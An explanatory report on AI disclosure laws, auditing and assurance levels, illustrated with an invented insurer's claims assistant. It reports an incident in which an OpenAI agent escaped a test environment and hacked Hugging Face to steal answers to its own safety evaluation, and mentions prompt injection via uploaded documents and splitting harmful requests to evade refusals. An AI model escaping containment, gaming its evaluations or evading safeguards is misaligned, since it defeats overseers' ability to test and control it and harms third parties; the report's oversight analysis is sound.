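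The UK government suggests a similar order, with complete information for central government authorities, much the same for independent evaluators (decided case by case), selected facts for downstream users, and general summaries for the public. It adds other AI developers, who could learn from each other's incidents and risk assessments without seeing commercially sensitive details.

A provider can often give different readers the same fact at different levels of precision. On the European Commission's form, the EU's AI Office may obtain a model's number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and companies building on the model learn only which of eight ranges it falls in. For the computing power used in training, the AI Office may obtain two significant figures, national authorities may obtain the order of magnitude, and the companies get nothing. Providers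 should give the companies the information meant for them without being asked, but officials must request theirs and state a legal basis and a purpose.

Some details belong only in the confidential tiers. The public can safely know that a filter stopped 188 of 200 test attacks, but the text of the twelve successful attacks should go only to people who will fix or check the filter. Publishing a detailed training method could help a competitor, or help someone build a similar model without safeguards. An auditor may need to read the claim files behind a test, but those files contain names and addresses, so everyone else should get only totals. The UK government suggests sending some cybersecurity details straight to security agencies.

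Customers may not find out about an incident that a developer reports confidentially to a regulator. Incident reports under the Illinois and New York laws are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public will get only anonymised, aggregated accounts once a year, from January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. The software firm might never learn from the state that its supplier had an incident, so it would need a contract term requiring the supplier to tell it.

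### What each legal document contains

| Document | Reader | Main fields | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state transparency report | Public | Contact, release date, languages, output types, uses and restrictions; from large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement | Training data, everyday errors, human oversight |
| EU model documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities | Design, training, data, computing power, energy; for models with systemic risk, evaluation results and adversarial testing | Incidents, handling of customers' data |
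| EU information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Companies building on the model | Tasks, use policy, size, input limits, licence, integration, data sources | Test results, specific failures |
| Model Documentation Form | Readers of both annexes, field by field | Most of the two lists above | Test results, specific failures, incidents |
| EU public summary of training content | Public | Datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data, removal of illegal content | Everything except data |
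| EU instructions for high-risk systems (Article 13) | Deployers | Purpose, accuracy, risks, human oversight, maintenance, logs | Incidents, most training details |
| EU documentation for high-risk systems (Annex IV) | Authorities and notified bodies | Versions, outside models used, signed test reports, changes, monitoring plan | Handling of customers' data |

The American reports are short. The California and Illinois legislatures chose the same seven basic fields, and the same four additions for large developers, as New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The additions concern catastrophic risk, so the insurer could read the whole report without learning how well the model reads a policy.

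The EU requires more, but the company that needs the most useful facts may still not get them. Article 53 of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires developers to give companies that build on a model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it. The minimum list in the Commission's *Annex XII* includes neither test results nor known failures, and the Model Documentation Form has no fields for them. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes evaluation results in the detailed list for authorities if a model poses systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore request the invented developer's results, while the software firm could receive a completed form that contains none. The firm should ask for the results, citing the broader duty in Article 53.

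Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary. A software firm that chose such a model might have to identify the model's weaknesses on its own.

The training summary is meant mainly for people with legal rights over the data, such as authors. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it includes the names of the crawlers that collected web pages and the period of collection. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that providers must also list the top 10% of scraped domains by data volume, or 5% for smaller companies. Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish already applied to new models, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

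The best pattern for the invented software firm is the European Commission's *Article 13*, although the claims assistant probably falls outside the high-risk rules. *Article 13* requires providers to tell deployers how accurate a system is, what reduces that accuracy, how people should oversee the system and how to collect its logs. *Annex IV* adds test reports dated and signed by the person responsible, which an auditor would want.

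### Using one document for several duties

A developer can use one report for all three American states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as sharing a "core regulatory template", and all three let a developer put the required fields in a system card. Only Illinois requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in machine-readable form, so a card that meets the Illinois rule should also meet the other two.

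In the EU, the Model Documentation Form serves both the authorities and the companies building on a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents it as an easy way for signatories of the voluntary code to compile the information. The training summary has its own compulsory template, but the form uses the same categories of data source, so a provider can reuse its answers.

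A developer that sells in both North America and Europe could keep one master record, mark who may read each field, and produce every document from that record. This would also prevent a common mistake, in which the public card and the confidential file give different release dates or describe different versions.

### Updates, formats and redactions

A disclosure can be a one-off document or a record that the provider keeps current. The American laws require a new report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and large developers define in their own safety frameworks which modifications are substantial. Several small updates could therefore change a model's behaviour without triggering a report. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must keep their documentation up to date. Under the voluntary code, they should also store it for at least ten years, according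 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Providers should keep old disclosures available. If the policyholder with the flooded kitchen disputes a decision made in March, the relevant disclosure is the one for the version in use then. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) supports this with a version field and links to earlier summaries.

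Machine-readable entries let software compare disclosures. An insurer with forty AI suppliers could get an alert whenever one of them changed a model version or a data-retention period. Illinois legislators wanted the machine-readable format to "facilitate verification of model claims", but they named no standard, so two developers' files may not be comparable. A provider can publish numbers and dates as structured data, but prose is better for explaining why a failure occurs and what staff should do about it.

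California and New York allow redactions on the same grounds as Illinois, such as trade secrets and public safety, and also generally require developers to explain them. A developer probably could not redact a poor test score just because it might hurt sales. Article 53 lets developers withhold a wider range of confidential business information from the companies building on their models, and does not require them to mark what they leave out.

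Marking omissions takes little effort and helps the reader considerably. If the developer writes, "We have withheld two test results because they describe an attack that still works," the software firm learns that a weakness exists and can ask for a confidential briefing. If the developer silently deleted the results, the firm would assume that the list was complete.

### Trade secrets, attackers and unread documents

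Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. This is a fair objection to publishing a training method or an exact data mix, though giving different readers different levels of precision mostly answers it. The objection is much weaker for known failures. Knowing that a model misses exclusions in long policies does not help a rival build a better one, although the rival could use the information in its sales pitch. Smith and Luka separate protective reasons for secrecy, such as preventing misuse, from commercial ones, such as protecting a product's image.

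The objection about attackers is stronger, because even a bare result can help them. An attacker who reads that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen learns which model to use. The UK government recommends withholding information that exposes weaknesses or spreads dangerous capabilities, unless publishing it would reduce the risk enough. It also warns against rules strict enough to cause excessive secrecy, and suggests an independent panel to oversee such decisions. Few of the insurer's questions raise this problem.

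Critics also point out that few people read these documents. In a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers, Smith and Luka found that only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card. Google funded the guide, and the end users were only part of the sample, but the figure is believable. One reply is that a few expert readers can protect everyone else. For example, if the software firm's engineers read the developer's card and change the product, the policyholder benefits without opening the card.

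That reply doesn't help the policyholder understand a refusal. The end users in the survey most wanted sources, privacy information and signs of the system's confidence, all of which belong in the product or the letter. The insurer's letter could state that AI drafted the decision, cite the policy page the AI relied on, and explain how to ask for a person to review it. A long card can also make important facts hard to find, which is a good reason to put a one-page sheet in front of it.

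### A one-page sheet for the insurer

The state frontier laws do not require the software firm to write such a sheet, but the insurer could ask for one. All the facts in this example are invented.

| Entry | What the software firm tells the insurer | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Assistant 3.2, released 4 November 2026. It runs on the developer's model version of 10 September. | Exact version and notice of any replacement |
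| Uses | Drafts decisions on home claims in English, up to $50,000. Not for injury claims or suspected fraud. | Confirmation that its use policy allows this |
| Training data | We did no further training. The model's data ends in January 2026. The developer has not told us whether it includes insurance policies. | The whole entry |
| Tests | We used 600 past claims that senior adjusters had decided. The assistant disagreed with them on 31. | Nothing |
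| Known failures | It missed an exclusion in 9 of 60 policies over 60 pages long, and in 4 of 540 shorter ones. Staff should read the exclusions in long policies themselves. | Whether the model causes this and when a fix is due |
| Safeguards | Our filter stopped 188 of 200 attempts to hide instructions in uploaded documents. You cannot switch it off. We have not seen test results for the developer's filter. | Test results for its own filter |
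| Human oversight | A claims handler must read the cited policy page before refusing a claim. Allow six minutes. | Nothing |
| Data handling | We delete claim files after 30 days. The developer tells us that it deletes them after seven and does not train on them. We have not checked. | Its retention period and training policy |
| Incidents | On 12 August, version 3.1 read the wrong policy in 14 claims. We corrected all 14 within two days. The developer has told us of no incidents. | Any incident affecting the model or our data |
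| Changes | Version 3.2 uses a newer model. We repeated all 600 tests. Total disagreements fell from 40 to 31, but missed exclusions in long policies rose from 5 to 9. | What it changed in the model |

The firm can complete only the entries on tests and human oversight without the developer's help. It separates what it checked, what the developer told it and what it doesn't know, so the insurer can see where to press for more. A completed EU form would help with the version, the uses and some of the training data, but the firm would have to negotiate for the filter's test results, details of the developer's incidents and the retention period for claim files.

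The test of long policies was also small. With 9 failures in 60, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 26%, and the rise from 5 to 9 could be chance. Since its oldest policies run to eighty pages, the insurer could ask for a test on several hundred long policies and avoid using the assistant for claims on those policies until it has the results.

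## How to tell whether a disclosure is complete and true

Outsiders can check much of a provider's disclosure without the provider's help. They can check it against a list of required items, compare it with the provider's other documents, see whether it describes the provider's tests well enough to repeat, repeat some of those tests, and compare its claims with incidents and staff reports. Each step usually takes more work than the one before. These checks are good at finding gaps and contradictions but poor at exposing a careful lie, so penalties for false statements also matter.

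### Gaps and contradictions

A missing item is the easiest fault to find. In a few minutes, a reader can check a disclosure against the fields that the state frontier laws require. For example, a large developer must state to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, so a report that doesn't mention them is incomplete even if none took part.

Vague entries can pass this check. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, used to accept broad descriptions of what a model could do. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) decided that "text generation" was not a useful description, and asked for the capabilities that each company had specifically trained for. A customer's checklist should be just as specific. It should ask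 "How many of the 600 test claims did the assistant get wrong?" rather than "Do you test for errors?", which a provider can answer with only a yes.

An AI agent can do some of the searching. Wan and colleagues built one to look for six companies' disclosures on 100 topics. For each company, it found relevant information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 topics, and missed information they had found on an average of 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so someone who knew the subject had to check its results. The agent ran on a 2025 model, and a current model would probably do better.

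Readers can also compare a disclosure with the company's earlier ones. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In 2025 neither company disclosed the equivalent information about its newer model. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems caught misuse and when it suspended users, but it gave much less detail in its card for the later o3 model. A customer who relied on a practice should ask whether it continues, because a shorter account doesn't prove that the company has dropped it.

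Some contradictions are only slips. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score in the index as 46 in one passage and 43 in another, and Meta's as both 31 and 28. The thirteen companies' scores average to the published 40.69 only if Anthropic's is 46 and Meta's is 31.

### OpenAI's framework and its system card

A more serious comparison, between OpenAI's safety framework and the company's conduct, led to what may become the first test of California's SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

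Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card.

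Outsiders could see that the two documents were hard to reconcile, but they couldn't settle the dispute. OpenAI based its judgment about autonomy on indirect tests and its own experts' opinions, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The state Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

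OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by amending the framework before the release. California law lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A clarification in a system card is a poor substitute, because readers can't tell whether the company is explaining the existing rule or changing it.

### Repeating the provider's tests

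To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, the test cases, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Only IBM did so for tests of risk, and no company did so for tests of safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorised answers. These findings concern models current in May 2025.

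Customers can often run a similar test on their own cases. In the invented supply chain, the software firm reported that its assistant disagreed with senior adjusters on 31 of 600 claims, or about 5%. Suppose the insurer tests the assistant on 200 of its own past claims. If the assistant disagrees with the adjusters on 14 of them (7%), the difference could easily be due to chance. If it disagrees on 24 (12%), chance is an unlikely explanation, and the insurer should ask the firm for its test cases. The firm may still have told the truth, because the insurer's claims may be harder than the ones the firm used.

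The model customers use may also differ from the one the developer tested. Companies sometimes quantize a model (store its numbers less precisely) to make it cheaper to run, and this can change its answers. A careful tester records the version and date, repeats the test on another day, and asks about quantization before accusing anyone of a false claim.

Claims about dangerous capabilities are much harder to check by testing the public version. The developer may have tested a version that lacks the usual safeguards and isn't available to the public. An outsider who sends the public version hundreds of questions about pathogens will mostly measure its filters, and may lose their account.

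### Comparing claims with incidents

An incident can reveal what a disclosure left out. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and spent several days hacking into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in an attempt to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. A letter to OpenAI from a group of state attorneys general, issued by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the agent. It also cites a Reuters report whose sources said OpenAI didn't notice for a week. A customer could compare that account with whatever the company had published about how it contained and monitored its agents.

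The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, and that OpenAI did so voluntarily. California defines critical safety incidents as narrowly as Illinois does, so a developer that reports none may still have had a serious security failure. A customer should also search news reports, court records and the accounts of affected companies.

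### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index gives the best long-term picture of how much AI companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model does and how people use it. Two researchers independently score each indicator 1 if the company has disclosed enough and 0 if it hasn't, and the total is the company's score. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. They then showed each company its provisional score, and the companies' replies and corrections raised the average score by almost ten points.

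| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 | 95 |

Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, while the other seven companies' scores fell. Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Companies have scored poorly on training data throughout, earning only 20% of the points for data in the 2023 edition and 15% of the points for the properties of their data in 2025.

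The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 probably overstates the decline in openness. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that write their own reports can add unpublished facts, and in 2025 they scored about twice as high as companies whose reports the researchers wrote. The withdrawn facts about OpenAI and AI21 Labs are better evidence that some companies became less open.

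Companies that sell their models mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information and give suppliers a reason to provide it. The business group had only four companies, so this is weak evidence that customers' questions can lead companies to disclose more.

The index measures openness, not safety. A company gets the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for a reassuring one, and disclosing the water used in training counts as much as naming the outside evaluators who looked for risks. IBM scored 95 because it answered nearly every question, but its model could still be less safe than one from a company that scored 40. The researchers also assessed companies' disclosures without inspecting the records behind them.

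Future editions may have less to score if more disclosure becomes confidential. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. Regulators may learn more as a result, but outsiders cannot see or compare the documents.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Few outsiders have checked whether developers follow their published safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to the frameworks' newness, scarce public information and a lack of standardised outside audits. METR's reviews of companies' risk reports go further than most because they draw on internal material.

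For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. In July 2026 the grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The previous edition of the index concluded that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). But the grades combine the quality of a framework with other evidence, so readers cannot tell from them whether a particular company obeyed its own rules. A company could follow a weak framework faithfully and still get a poor grade.

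An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept their older voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Wan and colleagues describe similar research, which found that 11 of 16 companies that made pledges to the Biden administration had published nothing about securing their weights by the end of 2024. A company may protect its weights well without saying so, so researchers who rely on public documents can mistake silence for a broken promise. When Wan and colleagues asked about weight security for the 2025 index, some companies disclosed their measures for the first time.

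### What a false statement can cost

California and Illinois both ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both states also forbid large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The developer must meet both conditions. Suppose it compares its test reports with what looks like a complete list of versions, then says it tested every release. If an engineer had left one version off the list, the exception would probably protect the developer. A developer that sincerely believed the claim but never checked a list would have a much weaker defence.

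The good-faith exception covers only statements. The laws separately require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and that duty has no such exception. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company could have broken the law even if it had described its position honestly.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to add the good-faith exception and lower the maximum penalty from $10 million. Strict liability for every mistake might have encouraged developers to say as little as possible. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an article on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much even the narrower ban would discourage disclosure. One argued that companies already had good reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another replied that the incentive could always get stronger. The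 required summaries limit this problem because they prevent large developers from staying silent, although developers can still write them vaguely.

Prosecutors will often need staff to help prove that a statement was false. Both states forbid developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to state or federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

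These protections do not cover an employee who goes to a journalist or a customer. They also don't cover employees of the invented software firm, because it isn't a frontier developer. An engineer there who knew the firm had made up its test results would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

Consumer-protection law applies more widely, and could cover false claims about accuracy or privacy as well as catastrophic risk. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI's actions in the Hugging Face incident may have violated state and federal laws, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes. The US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents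 on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The coalition's letter and the subpoenas are demands for information and do not establish that either company misled anyone.

### Researchers who test without permission

Independent researchers can find problems that a provider missed or chose not to publish, but their tests may break its terms of service. Many providers forbid users from bypassing safeguards or generating harmful material, and a researcher has to try to bypass a safeguard to learn whether it works. The provider can suspend the researcher's account, which ends the study, or threaten to sue.

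*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a provider promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also agrees not to suspend their accounts for that work, since a researcher with only the legal promise could still lose access halfway through a test.

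*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adds a scheme for reporting flaws, modelled on how security researchers report software bugs. Researchers would use a standard form, providers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and a coordinating body would pass each report to everyone affected. In the invented supply chain, a researcher who found that hidden text in a claim document could change the assistant's decision might report it only to the software firm. If the weakness came from the model, the developer and its other customers would need to know too.

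Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI gave a detailed description of its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, while Anthropic left out key terms of its bounty. Five of the 13 companies disclosed that they gave outside researchers free credits to use their models. The index also has an indicator for whether a company publishes its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers.

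The main objection is that a safe harbour would shield bad actors. Someone caught asking a model for help with malicious software could claim to be doing research, and the provider might hesitate to close the account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted institutions such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals against suspensions. Vouching gives a provider more assurance before testing starts, but it could exclude capable researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. Anyone can appeal, but only after the provider has interrupted their work.

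The legal promise carries less risk than the objection implies. It would not prevent criminal prosecution, and it would cover only people who followed rules such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. Protecting accounts is riskier, because a malicious user could keep getting answers during a review. A provider could reduce that risk by limiting the most dangerous biological and cybersecurity tests to approved researchers, while letting anyone test whether a claims assistant overlooks an exclusion.

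## Setting the scope, the criteria and the level of assurance

Whoever commissions an audit must decide what the auditor will examine, which criteria to apply and how confident the auditor must be in the conclusion. A careful and honest auditor can still produce a misleading report if the client chose the wrong thing to examine or criteria that were too easy to meet. The client should make these decisions before asking for bids, because auditors who propose their own scope could win the work by offering to examine less.

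### Model, application or organisation

Mökander and colleagues divide the auditing of language models into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its procedures, quality management and how it assigns responsibility. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular product. Auditors look at its performance, handling of unexpected inputs and truthfulness, and at whether an attacker could extract personal data from it. An application audit examines a product that uses the model. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is legal and fits the uses the model's developer allows, then study how the product's outputs affect different groups of people before and after release.

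In the invented supply chain, a governance audit would cover the developer's launch approvals, a model audit would cover how well the model reads long documents, and an application audit would cover refused claims. The findings of each audit should inform the others. If the model auditors find a weakness with long documents, the application auditors should check whether the software firm accounted for it. Records of wrong refusals should go back to the developer, and the governance auditors should check that the developer acts on them.

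The insurer could not rely on a model audit alone. A model may score well on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 fields, and still give false answers in a specialised area such as insurance exclusions. Singapore has tried assessing AI closer to where it is used. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, which began in February 2025, specialist testing firms worked with organisations that had deployed generative AI. The pilot concentrated on technical testing, which is only part of an application audit.

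Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for every company that develops and supplies language models, and use application audits more selectively. They don't propose governance audits for companies that build on those models, because there are too many such companies. This leaves a gap for the insurer, which needs to know whether the software firm tests its updates. The insurer can fill it by extending the application audit to cover the firm's procedures for testing and approving changes.

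For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues argue that the company as a whole is the most important thing to audit. An accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the rest, and they describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known model and misses a riskier one, such as a version with fewer safeguards that only employees use.
- The developer changes the instructions, filters or tools around a model, so the version in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested.
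- Safe parts combine into an unsafe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help when a program splits the request across several.
- The product has strong security but the training systems do not. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

They therefore want auditors to study a developer's models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because unexplained use of computing power may point to a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) also argues for looking beyond the finished model, because someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the model.

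A whole-company audit is right for a regulator that wants to know whether a developer controls catastrophic risks, but the insurer would learn little from it about flooded kitchens. Brundage and colleagues don't cover companies that only build on other companies' models, and they say an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too. The insurer probably can't make the developer commission an audit. It can still learn a lot from a narrower audit if the auditor states clearly what they took on trust about the model.

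### What to judge the evidence against

| Criteria | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | The provider did what the law requires | Whether the law requires enough |
| The provider's own framework or policy | The provider kept its promises | Whether the promises were good enough |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | The provider has a working system of policies, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews | How well any particular model or product performs |
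| The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | The provider's practices match the outcomes that the client selected from the framework | Whether the client selected the right ones, because NIST set no pass mark |
| A performance threshold | The system's error rate was below a limit on a set of test cases | Whether the test cases resemble real ones |

A client can combine several kinds of criteria. The Illinois audit, for example, tests compliance with a statute that requires the developer to follow its own framework. A customer that mainly cares about errors should include a performance threshold. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are already on sale, but a provider could meet every requirement of that standard and still supply an assistant that misreads policies.

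*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Vague promises cause most of the difficulty in a compliance review. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would keep that promise whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditional commitments, which state the circumstances in which the company must consult an expert.

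They also suggest turning a framework into a list of controls before the review starts, so that the auditor can check each one. To check a promise to test every release, for example, the auditor would need a version list, dated test reports and launch approvals. If a promise is too vague to turn into a control, the auditor should report that nobody can determine whether the company kept it, which is more informative than a pass.

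The choice of criteria can reverse a result. Suppose the software firm's policy requires its assistant to agree with senior adjusters on at least 90% of test claims. The assistant disagreed on 31 of 600, or about 5%, so it passes. Suppose the insurer instead requires the assistant to miss an exclusion in no more than 5% of policies, whatever their length. It missed one in 4 of 540 shorter policies (0.7%) but in 9 of 60 policies over 60 pages long (15%), so it fails. Had the insurer applied the 5% limit to all 600 policies together, the assistant would have passed with 13 misses, or about 2%. Whoever sets a performance threshold therefore needs to specify the groups of cases to which it applies, as well as the number.

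Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be free to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. They also suggest recording the questions, measures and pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the company could notice the problem with long policies and then argue that the overall figure had always been the test.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors in other industries give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers.

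| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, sometimes with filters off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of the company's statements | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
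| 2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Some of the internal workings of the main systems; test logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its launch rules |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
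| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

A higher level means stronger evidence, not a safer company. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards were very poor.

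At level 1, the auditor can find both dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but can't tell whether staff follow the documents. The conclusion also applies to only one system and goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit.

Level 2 relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads its launch records and interviews staff, which can reveal carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and differences between policy and practice. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. A company could probably still deceive the auditor, for example by hiding a whole training run.

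Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it, and a few have. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, whose models are likely to pose the most serious risks first. One possible definition of the leading group is any company that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available at the time. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The extra money seems well spent for a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, because the most useful thing to learn about a safety framework is whether staff follow it, and a level 1 audit can barely check that.

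In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, partly because the auditor would have to be confident that nothing important was missing. An employee can turn off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick, and proving that nobody did is very hard. Auditors would need to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, and the methods for doing so are immature. They would also need to keep checking, because a complete list of systems could be wrong the next day.

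Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would best prove a company's honesty are often the ones it most needs to protect. Cryptography could let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the underlying data, but the methods still require too much computing power for frontier models. Researchers have tried confidential testing only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon. They expected that problems such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China would require level 4.

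No one has to use these levels. Illinois's list of what an audit report must contain, for example, does not include a level of assurance. A client can still require the auditor to state what the auditor took on trust, which would help readers even without an official label.

### The period and the size of a deviation that matters

An auditor can examine a system on a single day or over a period. Suppose the software firm requires a second engineer to approve every change to its filter. On a single day, the auditor could confirm that the rule exists and perhaps see one approval. Over six months, the firm might make forty changes, and the auditor could check whether it followed the rule when it was busy. Customers who want to know whether a control works should ask for an audit that covers a period.

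Different parts of a provider need checking at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing launches and incidents as they happen, and automatically monitoring settings that can change daily. Homewood and colleagues suggest a compliance review every 12 months for companies that want to do more than the minimum.

The client should also settle materiality, which means how large a deviation must be to change the conclusion. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) explains that financial auditing standards require auditors to set materiality according to what users of the accounts need to know. Financial auditors can usually express a deviation in money, but AI auditors have no common unit, and simply counting deviations can be misleading. In the example of the fourteen versions, the developer failed to test three before release.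 That might hardly matter if all three only corrected how the model wrote dates, but it would matter a great deal if one was the most capable model the developer had ever released.

It makes sense to define materiality with both a numerical threshold and a rule about importance. A client might treat missing paperwork as material only if it affects more than 5% of versions, but treat even one untested increase in capability as material.

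A low threshold for review finds more problems but also raises more false alarms. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) considers algorithms that rank people, such as job applicants. A reviewer would change one detail, such as an applicant's graduation year, and see how far that person moved in the ranking. If a move of 10 percentile points triggered a review, about 40% of such changes would need one, a heavy burden on the people judging them. At 20 points, only about 8% would, but real discrimination might go unnoticed. The paper uses 15 points as an illustration and recommends setting the threshold separately for each field.

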